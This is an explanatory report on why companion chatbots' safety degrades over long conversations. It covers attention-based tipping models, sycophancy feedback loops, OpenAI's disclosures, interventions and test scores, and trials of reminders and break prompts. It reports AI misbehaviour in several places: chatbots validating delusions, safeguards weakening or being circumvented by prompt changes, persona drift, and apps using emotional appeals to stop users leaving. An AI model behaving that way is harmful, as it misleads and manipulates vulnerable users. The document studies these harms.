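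The largest model in this line of work is Llama-3.1-70B, with 70 billion parameters. In *Temperature-driven inversion and nonlinear dynamics in ChatGPT-like AIs*, Johnson, Huo and Li (2026) tested whether its internal states reflect how repetitive its output is. They averaged those states separately for the most and least repetitive quarters of a set of generated texts, and drew a line between the two averages. They then generated 140 new texts and measured where the model's states fell along that line. More repetitive texts had average positions closer to the repetitive end, with a rank correlation of 0.93 (1 would be a perfect match). Shifting the model's state towards that end also made its output more repetitive, so the state helps cause the repetition.

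This is stronger evidence than the 19 of 21 result, but it concerns repetition, not harm. Part of the match also comes from the temperature setting, which controls how random the model's choices are. Among texts generated at the same temperature, the correlation was 0.57. Johnson and colleagues also averaged the position over the whole text, so their result doesn't show that the opening lines can predict how a text will go.

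### From small models to companion chatbots

Outsiders can't compute the formula for ChatGPT because OpenAI doesn't publish the model's internal vectors. Johnson and Huo instead compare the formula with findings from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit that found harmful content in 53% of GPT-4o's replies to high-risk prompts. They point to four similarities: the rate of harm varied by topic, changes to the prompt or context could get around the safeguards, harmful replies grew more severe, and the same prompt gave different results on different tries. They argue that each follows from a separate part of the formula. But a chatbot with ordinary, patchy safety training and some randomness would probably also behave in all four ways.

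The formula allows for chatbots that never tip. Safety training can move B and D far enough apart that B·D never exceeds B·B, which keeps acceptable output stable. Johnson and Huo accept this, but add that an unfamiliar topic or a hostile prompt could undo it. In the experiment by Nicholls and colleagues, GPT-4o became more dangerous as its history with "Lee" grew, while Claude Opus 4.5 became safer. The formula is consistent with both results, but it would have predicted them only if someone had first measured the arrows in those two models.

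In *Multispin Physics of AI Tipping Points and Hallucinations*, Johnson and Huo (2025) call the formula essentially exact for a single basic attention head but expect real systems to be only "very crudely similar". *Simple picture of how output from ChatGPT-like AI shifts from good to bad* (Johnson and Huo, 2026), since published in PNAS Nexus, also presents a minimal mechanism in one effective head. In July 2026, Huo and Johnson wrote that this single-head picture had spread into legal commentary despite its "massive over-simplifications".

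Their July paper puts many layers back into the model. The tip comes when the opening prompt's share of the needle falls to a critical level. For a single head, with the arrows from the worked example and a prompt of A alone, that level is 42%. In the simplified version they can solve, extra layers delay the tip because each one adds some of the prompt back into the blend. When they stripped GPT-2 down to attention alone, the output still tipped, though into repetition. The main test result is the same 19 of 21, and the imbalance between immediate and delayed cases is reported only in the supplement. The paper also cites two other physicists, Bhattacharjee and Lee, who tested a related picture of attention on GPT-2.

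To apply the formula to a companion chatbot, someone would have to choose the sample phrases. This is much harder for dependence than for the shape of the Earth, where it is easy, because "I'm always here for you" might comfort one user and help to isolate another. An operator that rents its model from another company may also have no access to the internal vectors, and without them it couldn't compute n* even with perfect phrases.

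### A second look at the Moore conversations

The only test on real companion-style conversations uses Moore and colleagues' collection of chat logs from 19 harmed users. Johnson and Huo analyzed 207,443 chatbot messages from 3,278 of these conversations to find what predicted whether the next chatbot message would be harmful, according to the original study's labels. They fitted a statistical model with three main predictors: the share of earlier content that was harmful, whether the user's last message was harmful, and the length of the conversation so far.

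The share of harmful content earlier in the conversation had an odds ratio of 4.7, which would raise a one-in-five chance of a harmful reply to slightly more than half. A harmful last message from the user had an odds ratio of 2.7. Conversation length had an odds ratio of 1.04, with a margin of error from 0.92 to 1.17, which is consistent with no effect. Johnson and Huo conclude that conversations go wrong because of their content, not their length. They also say no competing account predicts this ordering.

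The finding about content is believable, but their theory isn't needed to explain it. A conversation full of delusional talk is likely to contain more of it because the same user is still talking to the same model, usually about the same subject. The labels may also exaggerate the link. The Gemini model that assigned them read each message together with the three before it, so a harmful message from the user could have made the reply look worse than it was.

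Comparing the three odds ratios is risky because each one gives the effect of a one-unit increase, and the paper's main text doesn't give the units for the share of harmful content or for length. If the figure of 4.7 describes the very large change from no harmful content to only harmful content, it can't be compared directly with the effect of one user message.

The result for length matters most for warnings, but it doesn't rule out that length causes harm. If long conversations go wrong because small lapses pile up and the chatbot continues the pattern, length causes harm by raising the share of harmful content. A statistical model that holds this share constant would then show little separate effect of length. Experiments are a better guide here, and in the replay test GPT-5.4 behaved worse with a longer history, even after the researchers allowed for how often the same behaviour had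 already appeared.

Johnson and Huo present the reanalysis as confirming a forecast. They say they posted the formula and its predictions for long conversations in April 2025, 11 months before the data came out. The formula was public by then, but the predictions are harder to find. The April paper is about output that tips in the middle of one response. So is the main text of their September version, which adds up the items in a prompt but never compares the share of harmful content with length.

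A reader could have worked out from the formula that more D-like content brings the tip closer, but it's less clear that anyone could have worked out that length wouldn't matter. Repeating the second conversation in the worked example keeps the mix the same but doubles the numerator, so n* before rounding rises from 3.3 to 6.7. Under the formula, then, a longer conversation of that kind tips later. The extension to chats may deal with this, but it appears in a paper published after the data's release.

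### Harm without a tipping point

If Morrin and colleagues are right that risk usually builds gradually, there may be no single moment to predict. They compare looking only at a chatbot's output to aiming an alcohol programme only at people who already have jaundice.

The mathematics is compatible with gradual change. In Johnson and Huo's model, the needle moves a little with each output and only the choice between B and D is sudden, so one conversation can include both a slow build-up and a sharp change. Morrin and colleagues don't rule out sharp changes either. They note that in psychotherapy, sudden shifts often occur within or between sessions.

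The formula counts only what the chatbot writes, so n* has no meaning for someone who loses sleep to constant chatting but never receives a reply from group D. Morrin and colleagues want researchers to track the person as well. After a short conversation, researchers would ask how certain the person feels, whether they would consider evidence against their belief, and how strong their urge to continue is. They would then find out how the person slept.

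A more basic limit is that the user adds something new at every turn of a companion chat. In the flat-Earth tests, the model wrote everything after the first question, so the prompt determined what followed. Johnson and Huo account for the user's messages by recalculating n* each turn, which makes the result a forecast for the next reply. At turn 5, the formula can't predict what will happen at turn 200, because the user hasn't written the messages in between. A forecast one reply ahead could still be valuable to a system that monitors a conversation as it happens, but it can't help someone decide whether to start confiding in a chatbot.

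### Other explanations for the drift

If attention doesn't fully explain why chatbots and their users drift, the simplest other candidate is the accumulated conversation, which gives the model a pattern to continue. Moore and colleagues cite an experiment by Geng and colleagues in which models answered a moral dilemma differently, and used software tools differently, after ten rounds of discussion. This explanation is broadly compatible with Johnson and Huo's theory, which also puts the cause in the context, but unlike their theory, it has no formula for when the change happens.

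Another explanation is sycophancy, which doesn't require the chatbot to change during the conversation. Suppose a user thinks that a chatbot agrees with true ideas 80% of the time and with false ones 40% of the time. Each agreement should then double the odds the user gives to an idea, so an idea that began at one chance in a thousand reaches about 50% after ten agreements. If the chatbot actually agrees with everything, its agreements are no evidence that the idea is true, but the user has reasoned sensibly from a mistaken view of the chatbot. Testing the replies would reveal no tipping point, because the tenth is as sycophantic as the first, even though the user has become much more confident in the idea.

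In *Technological folie à deux*, Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2026) explain why chatbots tend to agree with users. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people tend to like replies that support what they already believe, so the model learns to validate users' beliefs. Dohnány and colleagues argue that this creates a loop in which the user's belief shapes the chatbot's replies, the replies strengthen the belief, and the stronger belief shapes later replies. The title borrows a psychiatric term for a delusion that two people share and reinforce in each other.

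To see whether the loop could work, the researchers ran 300 simulated conversations of ten turns about a worrying event at work. One copy of GPT-4o-mini played a user with some degree of paranoia, and another played the chatbot, with one of six personalities that ranged from inquisitive to paranoia-reinforcing. Paranoia on each side raised paranoia on the other. This shows that the loop can occur between two language models, but it is weaker evidence about people. It is also weaker evidence about ordinary chatbots, because the researchers told some of the simulated ones to reinforce paranoia. They intended those instructions to stand in for what a long conversation might do to a chatbot, so the study did not test whether long conversations have that effect.

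The model may also slide out of the assistant role and into another character. Dohnány and colleagues describe chatbots as playing roles that suit the conversation so far. That would fit Bing's persistence as Sydney, and GPT-4o's description of itself as "an emergent mind" after reading 116 turns of Lee's conversation. Researchers could measure this drift much as Johnson, Huo and Li measured repetition, by finding a direction in the model's internal activity that distinguishes ordinary assistant replies from replies in another character. If movement in that direction regularly came before harmful replies, it would be a more useful early sign than the number of messages.

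More than one of these explanations is probably right. In the replay experiments, GPT-4o got worse with more history even though the user's messages stayed the same, so changes in the user can't fully explain the decline. In the 30-day test by Sterna and colleagues, some models kept responding to the man's experiences as they had at the start, even as his illness progressed. Predicting both kinds of failure would require information about both the user and the model.

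### What a developer could say in advance

A developer can run many test conversations and count the turns before the first high-risk reply in each. Morrin and colleagues recommend this approach, which borrows a method from medical studies that measure the time until an event. The method can account for conversations that end before any high-risk reply. The developer could then publish a figure for each model version and type of user, such as the turn by which half of the test conversations with a manic user had produced a high-risk reply.

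An individual user would learn less from that figure than it seems. Suppose that every turn carries a 1% chance of the first unsafe reply. A quarter of conversations will have had one by turn 29 and half by turn 69, while an eighth will get past turn 200 without any. A warning at turn 69 would come too late for half of the users, even if the developer knew the risk exactly.

Knowing what is in the conversation should improve prediction, since the risk varies from turn to turn. A developer could report that a given model is more likely to endorse a delusion once it has already done so several times, or that its replies to suicidal users get worse after a troubled history of several hundred messages. The developer can test for both patterns before release. Such findings would make a harm foreseeable in the ordinary sense that it will happen to some users in known circumstances, even if no one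 could say which users or when.

No developer could honestly promise that conversations under a certain length are safe. Grok endorsed delusions from the start, and some of the conversations simulated by Weilnhammer and colleagues went wrong almost immediately. If a chatbot has persistent memory, a new chat may in effect continue a much longer conversation. More testing can't completely solve the problem either. Dohnány and colleagues point out that users can type an essentially unlimited range of things and that the model's replies are partly random, so nobody can test every case.

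A developer can, however, disclose how long its test conversations were. According to Morrin and colleagues, OpenAI reported in October 2025 on tests of 40 turns, and two months later Anthropic published results from tests that apparently ran to 15 turns. The longest conversation in the logs of the 19 harmed users had 5,067 messages.

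## What have companies told users about these changes?

OpenAI has publicly admitted that ChatGPT's safeguards can weaken in long conversations, without saying how long the conversations must be or how often this happens. *Helping people when they need it most* (2025), an OpenAI blog post of 26 August, says the safeguards work more reliably in short exchanges and that "as the back-and-forth grows, parts of the model's safety training may degrade". In OpenAI's example, ChatGPT may correctly point to a hotline when a user first mentions suicidal intent, but many messages later give an answer that breaks the company's own rules.

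This is a threshold disclosure, and it is blunter than Microsoft's remark about Bing drifting from its intended tone. But "many messages over a long period of time" could mean 50 messages or 5,000. The disclosure also appeared on a company blog, which someone in the middle of a long conversation with ChatGPT had no particular reason to read.

In the same post, OpenAI admitted that its safety filters had let through some replies they should have blocked, usually because a filter underestimated how serious the content was. It sets these filters more strictly for minors and people who haven't logged in. OpenAI said it was "tuning those thresholds" for intervention, but it published neither the old levels nor the new ones.

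OpenAI also described a failure that doesn't depend on the length of the conversation. It wrote that if a user who hasn't slept for two nights says he is invincible and can drive around the clock, ChatGPT might treat this as play and reinforce the idea by responding with curiosity.

### What a user sees during a chat

OpenAI introduced break reminders three weeks before the admission. Its *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) shows the pop-up, which has a message that the user has been chatting a while, the question "is this a good time for a break?", and two buttons, "Keep chatting" and "This was helpful". OpenAI didn't say how long a session must last before the pop-up appears, only that it would keep adjusting the timing.

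Nothing in the pop-up reminder suggests that a long chat might be less safe. OpenAI first presented it as a way to help people control their time, then listed it in the August admission among its safeguards for vulnerable users. A user who had read both posts might take the reminder as a safety notice, but anyone else would probably take it as advice about screen time.

OpenAI next announced, in *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2 September 2025), that it would soon send some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had picked. Reasoning models work through a problem at more length before answering. OpenAI said it was making the change because these models follow safety guidelines more consistently and are harder to manipulate.

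The September post gave "acute distress" as an example of what would trigger the switch. By the end of the month, the trigger was broader. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said the system being tested might switch models when a conversation touched on "sensitive and emotional topics" (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). The system decided whether to switch for each message, and ChatGPT would tell users which model was active "when asked".

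The Decoder reported that users got no notice when the switch happened. It also described one user's tests, in which harmless emotional messages and questions about ChatGPT's own persona went to the stricter model too. One person's tests can't establish a false-alarm rate, and OpenAI's announcements didn't give one. Some users found the practice patronising.

There is a decent case for switching models, since a different model can apparently rescue a conversation that has gone wrong. In the experiment by Nicholls and colleagues, GPT-5.2 Instant and Claude Opus 4.5 became more protective when they took over Lee's conversation from another model. The case for switching silently is much weaker, because if ChatGPT suddenly sounds colder, the user can't tell whether the model has drifted, a filter has flagged something they wrote, or a different model has taken over. Naming the model on request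 helps only people who already suspect a switch.

Since May 2026, ChatGPT has been able to take account of warning signs from earlier chats. OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", short notes that a model writes about earlier signs of suicide, self-harm or harm to others. ChatGPT uses them only when they are relevant to a serious risk, and keeps them for a limited time that OpenAI didn't specify. This addresses a weakness of safeguards that consider each chat separately, which may not connect a user's mention of suicide on Monday with the same user's question about medicine doses on Tuesday.

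In OpenAI's evaluations, the notes scored 4.93 out of 5 for relevance and 4.34 for factual accuracy, so some contain mistakes. The announcement doesn't mention notifying users when ChatGPT writes a note, or letting them read or correct it. A novelist whose research ended up in a note might find ChatGPT unusually guarded for a while without learning why.

*ChatGPT teen safety* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 31 October that the newest intervention would let ChatGPT end a chat automatically if the user seemed fixated on violence or on seriously harming someone. If this happens several times, OpenAI may pause the account. The company said the new safeguards would start rolling out within weeks.

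### Who else may find out

Some interventions involve other people, and OpenAI has told users more about the steps it takes than about what triggers them. In its August 2025 post, it said that a small team reviews conversations in which a user seems to be planning to harm others. The team can ban the account and may refer an imminent threat to the police. OpenAI said it was not referring self-harm cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private.

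OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) gives more detail on how the company handles potential violence. Automated systems flag an account or conversation, trained staff read it in context, and more serious cases get a deeper investigation with "structured criteria" for the level of risk. The company notifies the police when it sees an imminent and credible risk to others. It says it keeps the criteria flexible because a dangerous user may never mention a target, a method or a time. That is a reasonable argument against a rigid checklist, but it also means that users couldn't tell exactly where the threshold is even if they had the criteria. According to Constantin, OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026.

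OpenAI added an alert that adults at risk of suicide have to set up in advance. *Introducing Trusted Contact in ChatGPT* (2026) explains that a user can nominate another adult, who has a week to accept. If the monitoring system then detects talk of self-harm that suggests a serious safety concern, ChatGPT tells the user that it may notify the contact and suggests ways for the user to start a conversation with them. Human reviewers then assess the situation, ideally within an hour. If they share the concern, the contact gets a short message saying that self-harm came up in a worrying way, with no transcript.

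This is the best notice in OpenAI's published material. The user agrees to the arrangement beforehand, learns when it has been triggered, and has a chance to act before anyone else does. OpenAI has not defined "serious safety concern." Still, the notice would partly address the concern of the person in the Elon University survey who valued AI as a place to vent suicidal feelings without fear of action. Under the policies OpenAI has described, such a user need not expect the police, and a friend would be told only if the user had agreed to it.

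Teenagers have less say in whether someone else is alerted. If a parent has linked their account to a teenager's, OpenAI can alert the parent when its system and human reviewers detect possible acute distress. OpenAI says it shares only what the parent needs to support the teenager's safety, and parents can't read the chats.

The Youth AI Safety Institute's *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* shows how little a parent can learn from that description. The institute is part of the non-profit Common Sense Media and gets some of its money from companies whose products it tests. After OpenAI launched a teen version of ChatGPT in August 2026, the institute's testers explicitly discussed suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent account. None of the parent accounts received an alert. Alerts arrived only for accounts with weeks of sensitive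 conversations, and the institute suspects that the trigger depends more on accumulated history than on how serious a message is.

There are other possible explanations; for example, a human reviewer might have recognised a brand-new account full of crisis messages as a test. But if the institute is right, the alert works least well for a teenager who opens an account during a crisis, and parents could not tell that from OpenAI's promise of notifications "in limited high-risk situations".

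OpenAI estimates users' ages from their behaviour so that it can move minors into the teen version of ChatGPT. But it never moved the institute's test accounts that had registered as adults, even after testers told ChatGPT they were 13 and it acknowledged this. Three weeks later, OpenAI said it had strengthened the age-prediction system.

Teenagers who get the teen version see five introductory screens. The last, headed "Support your wellbeing", says that ChatGPT takes extra care with sensitive topics and may suggest a break. This message is much more comforting than the one on OpenAI's blog.

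### How many people show signs of crisis?

OpenAI has published estimates of how often its systems detect signs of trouble, which are the closest thing to a public figure for how many users its safeguards concern. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, compared with 0.07% for signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimates that 0.15% show possible signs of heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT, though these groups overlap. The institute puts ChatGPT's audience at more than a billion people a week as of September 2026. If the rates haven't changed, about 1.5 million people a week show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent.

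OpenAI warned that the estimates might change materially as its methods improve. Rare events are hard to count, and the company explained in a footnote that it has to tolerate some false positives to catch a useful share of the real cases. It compared this to testing for a rare disease.

The same arithmetic applies to any filter that acts on individual messages. OpenAI estimates that 0.01% of messages, or 100 in a million, show possible signs of psychosis or mania. In a million messages, a filter that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 90 correctly and 9,999 incorrectly, so more than 99% of its alarms would be false. To get roughly one false alarm for each true one, it would have to wrongly flag only one harmless message in 10,000.

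(These error rates are invented. OpenAI hasn't given the real ones in any of these posts.)

Whether so many false alarms matter depends on what each one triggers. A needless break reminder takes one click to dismiss, but a needless call to the police could be disastrous. This probably explains why OpenAI has people review a case before it alerts a parent or a trusted contact, but lets the software switch models automatically. Because the consequences differ so much, a single published "threshold" wouldn't be much use. Users would want to know roughly how often each action happens to people who were in no danger.

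OpenAI doesn't explain in these posts why it withholds the levels. It may be concerned that publishing them would help people get around its safeguards, since it lists sophisticated attempts to do so among its hard cases. That is a good reason to withhold the exact score at which a filter blocks a reply, but a poor one to withhold how often parental alerts fail to arrive, which would help parents far more than it would help anyone trying to evade the system.

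### Test results that few users will read

In the October 2025 post, OpenAI also estimated that its latest models stayed over 95% reliable in difficult long conversations. It had based these conversations on real situations and chosen them because the model was likely to fail. They are apparently the 40-turn tests that Morrin and colleagues mention. An accompanying chart covered requests for self-harm or suicide instructions, and OpenAI reported that the October model was safer and steadier over a long chat than its predecessor.

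The version of GPT-5 that people had been using since August did worse on the other tests. On more than 1,000 difficult mental-health conversations, it gave the desired response 27% of the time, against 92% for the new version. On emotional reliance, the figures were 50% and 97%. OpenAI built the tests around cases its models handled badly, so those rates don't describe ordinary chats. The clinicians it consulted also agreed on only 71% to 77% of judgements. Even so, OpenAI had introduced the August version as a clear improvement on GPT-4o in mental health emergencies, and users learned how badly it did on the harder test only once a replacement was ready.

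Most later results are in system cards, the technical documents that developers publish alongside new models. In the November 2025 card for GPT-5.1, OpenAI described its standard tests in this area as typically very long conversations that begin with bad replies from earlier models. Outside researchers did something similar with Lee's conversation.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026) uses a simulated user who reacts to the chatbot's replies over an extended conversation and tries to make it fail. The scores are the share of replies that broke no safety policy:

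| Model | Mental health | Emotional reliance | Self-harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 Instant | 81.8% | 97.6% | 84.2% |
| GPT-5.2 Instant | 100% | 99.2% | 97.6% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 100% | 99.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.5 Instant | 99.9% | 96.3% | 91.3% |

OpenAI called GPT-5.5 Instant largely comparable to its immediate predecessor, GPT-5.3 Instant. That is fair, but both did worse on self-harm than GPT-5.2 Instant. The share of replies that broke the rules in the self-harm test rose from 2.4% for GPT-5.2 Instant to 8.7% for GPT-5.5 Instant, which became ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI said it saw no increase in bad replies when it tried the model on real users, and that it would investigate the disparity. The test left out the filters and other outside safeguards that protect people using the actual product.

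The rate of violations per reply can be very different from the rate per conversation. If 8.7% of replies break the rules, and each reply is independent, only about one conversation in six would get through 20 replies without a violation. Violations probably cluster in a few bad conversations, so the true share of conversations without any should be higher. The card gives only one average per topic, with no breakdown by turn, so it doesn't show whether later replies are riskier than earlier ones, which was the subject of the August 2025 admission.

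Ten days later, the post about safety summaries reported large gains for the same model. In tests that spanned several conversations, safe responses improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and by 52% for harm to others. In long single conversations, the gains were 50% and 16%. The text doesn't give the starting rates, so a 50% improvement could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%. The tests differed from those in the system card, so the results don't contradict it. But someone who read only the post, which is much easier to read than the system card, would have learned about the improvements and not about the decline since GPT-5.2.

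OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports significant gains over GPT-5.6 Sol in conversations where no single message reveals an intent to harm but the whole exchange does. That skill differs somewhat from the one OpenAI said could degrade. In the August 2025 example, the user had stated the danger plainly, and the model stopped taking it into account. A model could get much better at inferring intent from hints and still apply its own rules less strictly after several hundred messages, as GPT-5.4 appeared to in the replay test.

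All of this is public, and OpenAI deserves some credit for publishing scores that got worse. But hardly anyone who confides in ChatGPT will have read a system card like this. It also covers virology and hacking, and readers need to know what "not_unsafe" means to understand its tables.

### Companies other than OpenAI

In late 2025, Character.AI ended open-ended chat for users under 18. This age-based rule is much easier to disclose than one triggered by what users write, because teenagers can know in advance that it applies to them. The company still has to determine which users are under 18, and the rule doesn't protect adults whose conversations turn harmful.

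Anthropic has also published multi-turn results, but they cover how its models behave, not when its product intervenes. OpenAI's practice doesn't show what Replika, Meta or Google tell their users, and a company that publishes less than OpenAI doesn't necessarily have weaker safeguards.

OpenAI describes its triggers in words and gives no cut-off or error rate. By contrast, Character.AI's age rule and Bing's earlier five-turn limit were exact.

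| Company | Known trigger | Action taken | Notice given to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Long session | Suggests a break | Pop-up in the chat |
| OpenAI | Suicidal intent | Refers to a helpline | Helpline details in the chat |
| OpenAI | Sensitive or emotional message | Another model replies | Model's name, if the user asks |
| OpenAI | Serious warning signs in earlier chats | Safety note shapes later replies | None described |
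| OpenAI | Serious self-harm concern, adult with a trusted contact | Human review, then possible alert | Message in the chat before the review |
| OpenAI | Possible acute distress, linked teen account | Human review, then possible alert to parent | None described for the teenager |
| OpenAI | Apparent plan to harm others | Human review, possible ban or police referral | User learns of a ban; none described for a referral |
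| OpenAI | Fixation on violence | Ends the chat, may pause the account | The chat ends |
| Character.AI | User under 18 | No open-ended chat | Public rule |

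## Do warnings and reminders protect the people who see them?

There is little evidence that warnings and reminders protect people who use companion chatbots, mostly because few researchers have tested them. The debate about status disclosures rests largely on indirect evidence, and there seem to be no published trials of risk warnings or break prompts in these products. Crisis referrals have the best evidence. Two randomised trials tested ways to get more people in distress to use them, but on a peer-support app and a helpline's website rather than in a companion chatbot.

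### Reminders that the chatbot isn't human

Some US states require companion chatbots to remind users regularly that they aren't human. Linnea Laestadius, a public health researcher at the University of Wisconsin-Milwaukee, and Celeste Campos-Castillo, who studies media and technology at Michigan State University, think these reminders could backfire. They explain why in *Reminders that chatbots are not human are risky*, a February 2026 opinion paper.

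Laestadius and Campos-Castillo argue that people in relationships with companion chatbots already know the chatbot can't feel anything and become attached anyway. According to UW-Milwaukee's *Reminding people they’re talking to chatbots may be ineffective or even harmful*, lawmakers assume that remembering this will make people less attached. A reminder might instead strengthen the attachment. People may confide in a chatbot because it won't judge them or gossip, and confiding tends to make people feel closer. WUWM, a Milwaukee radio station, reports that these confidences lack the legal protection of a conversation with a doctor or lawyer.

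They also worry that reminders could cause distress. Someone whose only comfort is a chatbot may feel lonelier when told that it isn't a person. In the worst case, a reminder that the companion belongs to another reality could encourage a user to try to join it by dying. Campos-Castillo says that a young person who died by suicide expressed this wish in a final message. The two researchers expect reminders to be riskier in a conversation about loneliness than in a less emotional one.

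Good evidence suggests that knowing a chatbot is an AI doesn't prevent people from becoming attached to it. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, had about 2,000 UK adults talk to an AI model for five to ten minutes every weekday for four weeks. The participants knew it was an AI, yet 44% chose to spend extra time saying goodbye to it at the end. *Emotional Support with Conversational AI* (2026) describes the same pattern in online discussions. Neither study varied how often people got a reminder, so neither shows that reminders are ineffective.

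The claim about confiding is weaker. *Study finds users disclose more to AI chatbots introduced as human* (Dolan, 2025) reports an experiment in which 22 adults revealed more when they believed their partner was a person. Laestadius and Campos-Castillo would predict the opposite, but the study was tiny, and introducing a new chatbot as an AI is different from reminding someone about a companion they have had for many months. *Stumbling Into AI Emotional Dependence* (2026) cites research finding that an AI label makes people feel less heard. If reminders do the same, they might reduce both attachment and comfort, so both sides could be right.

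The evidence on distress is indirect. One participant in *From Reliance to Overreliance* (2026) felt "really sad that I'm venting to an AI" because there seemed to be nobody else. This sadness came from knowing, without a reminder, that the chatbot was an AI. The claim that a reminder would make the sadness worse is only an inference. The argument about suicide is more speculative, since one person's final message can't show that reminders cause the wish it expresses.

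UBC's *Are you addicted to your AI chatbot?* (2026) describes a study of 334 Reddit posts about chatbot addiction, in which the researchers suggest that reminders within the chat could help. They point out that some users don't know that chatbots aren't real. A reminder would tell those users something new, whereas Laestadius is talking about people who knowingly seek out a chatbot. But Reddit posts can't show whether a reminder would work for either group.

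*A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), a 21-day trial with 183 people, gives some further support for reminders. It found no overall harm to people's social lives, but the chatbot had more influence on the relationships of people who saw it as more human-like. A reminder that made the chatbot seem less human might reduce that influence, whether good or bad, but the trial didn't test reminders.

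The chatbot's own behaviour may easily outweigh a label. Kirk and colleagues adjusted their model's internal activity to make some versions warm and others cold and formal. The warm versions moved users' view of the AI about 14 points closer to "friend" than the cold ones did, on a 100-point scale from tool to friend. In an experiment described by PsyPost, people shared more personal details in response to an AI that shared apparently personal details of its own. Maurich Novelli, Shergill and Teixeira (2026), in *Tool or Companion?*, argue for presenting chatbots as tools, which would at least keep the product's presentation consistent with its reminders.

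### Warnings that name a harm

A risk warning could be useful even to someone who knows that the chatbot is an AI, because many such people don't know how readily it agrees with them. There is even less evidence about these warnings. In a blog post, the Uehiro Oxford Institute questions whether ChatGPT's notice that it can make mistakes is enough, and doubts that even a better-designed notice would overcome the human tendency to see a mind in a chatbot. The post is an argument rather than a study, and the institute calls for research on the question.

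A successful warning could have helped the user in the earlier example, who underestimated the chatbot's sycophancy. The user believed that the chatbot agreed with 80% of true ideas and 40% of false ones, so ten agreements raised their confidence in an idea from one in a thousand to about 50%. If a warning had convinced them that the figure for false ideas was 70%, each agreement would have multiplied the odds by only 1.14, and ten would have raised their confidence to about four in a thousand.

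A modest correction could make a large difference if the user believed it and kept it in mind. Someone developing a delusion might do neither, particularly if the chatbot explained it away.

### Does a break help?

OpenAI has published no figures on whether ChatGPT's break reminders lead people to take breaks. 9to5Mac's *OpenAI updating ChatGPT to encourage healthier use* (2025) reports that when OpenAI introduced the reminders, it said it measures success by return visits rather than session length. Return visits are a poor measure of whether breaks protect anyone, since dependent users also come back every day.

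It isn't certain that using chatbots less would make most people better off. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports on a four-week experiment with more than 12,000 French adults, which found that talking to a chatbot may leave people lonelier. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Extended Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-week trial that assigned 981 people to text or voice and to different kinds of conversation. It found that these assignments had no significant effect on loneliness or dependence. The trial compared ways of using a chatbot, so it doesn't settle whether using one less would help.

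Even if breaks lead people to spend more time with friends, survey results suggest that this wouldn't undo most of the association between intensive companion use and lower well-being. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) found that people who used companions more intensively had lower well-being later, even after accounting for their earlier well-being. Among 331 people who kept using chatbots, the direct link had a coefficient of −0.11, and the part that ran through spending less time with others in person was −0.02, or about 15% of the total. A survey can't establish cause.

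A timer may also miss how attachment develops. In the four-week trial by Kirk and colleagues, sessions were meant to last at most ten minutes, so a reminder after three hours of continuous use would never have appeared. Yet participants' sadness at the end of conversations grew by about two points a week on a 100-point scale, mostly because of a jump in the last week, when they were about to lose access. It grew faster with the warm versions, even as users felt less understood by them. The warm versions' initial advantage in how engaging people found them also fell from 11 points to four.

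About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less, which the researchers treat as a possible sign of dependence. This happened to about one more person for every 23 who got a warm version instead of a cold one, and to one more for every 11 when the warm version was combined with emotional topics. Measured well-being didn't improve.

The effects depended on repeated exposure. Among another 1,506 people who had just one conversation, a warm version had no detectable effect on wanting AI companionship a month later. After four weeks of daily use, warm versions raised that desire by about six points. A single-session test of a reminder or break prompt could therefore miss both the problem and any benefit.

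### When the chatbot asks the user to stay

Some companion apps discourage users from taking a break. In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025) had GPT-4o play a user in short chats with six apps. After four exchanges, they sent a goodbye and recorded the reply. Across five of the apps, 37.4% of replies contained an emotional appeal, ranging from 13.5% for Chai to 59% for PolyBuzz. The rate was 31% for Replika and 26.5% for Character.AI. The sixth app, a wellness product called Flourish, never made such an appeal, so these appeals are avoidable.

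De Freitas and colleagues then tested the appeals on 1,161 US adults. Each person chatted with an AI companion called Jessie for 15 minutes, sent a goodbye and received one of six replies. They could leave at that point or keep talking for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average extra time | Average extra messages |
|---|---|---|
| Polite farewell | 16 seconds | 0.23 |
| Claims to exist only for the user | 42 seconds | 0.93 |
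| Complains that the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 0.98 |
| Presses the user for an answer | 55 seconds | 1.46 |
| Describes grabbing the user's arm | 63 seconds | 1.59 |
| Hints at one more thing to say | 98 seconds | 3.60 |

The paper's headline figure, that appeals increase engagement after a goodbye by up to 14 times, sounds dramatic because people who got a polite farewell sent almost no further messages. Even the most effective reply held people for less than two minutes, but it did so without making the conversation more enjoyable. Curiosity kept people reading after the hint, and anger led some to argue with the pushier replies. Three-quarters of the people who wrote back after an appeal repeated that they were leaving, many of them politely.

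In another experiment, the hint worked about equally well after five minutes of chat and after 15. Neither chat is much like a relationship of several months, in which a plea not to leave might be harder to refuse. Companies also have little commercial reason to drop the hint. When De Freitas and colleagues showed people the replies, the hint made them no more likely than a neutral farewell to say they would quit the app or criticise it, although replies in which the chatbot pleaded or pretended to grab the user did put people off.

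A user who accepts a break prompt and types goodbye gives the chatbot an opportunity to appeal to them to stay. Nobody seems to have tested break prompts and these appeals together, though the experiment would be inexpensive. Deleting an account can also bring an appeal. Neuroscience News reports that Character.AI's account-deletion message warned users that they would lose "the love we shared".

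### Do repeated warnings wear out?

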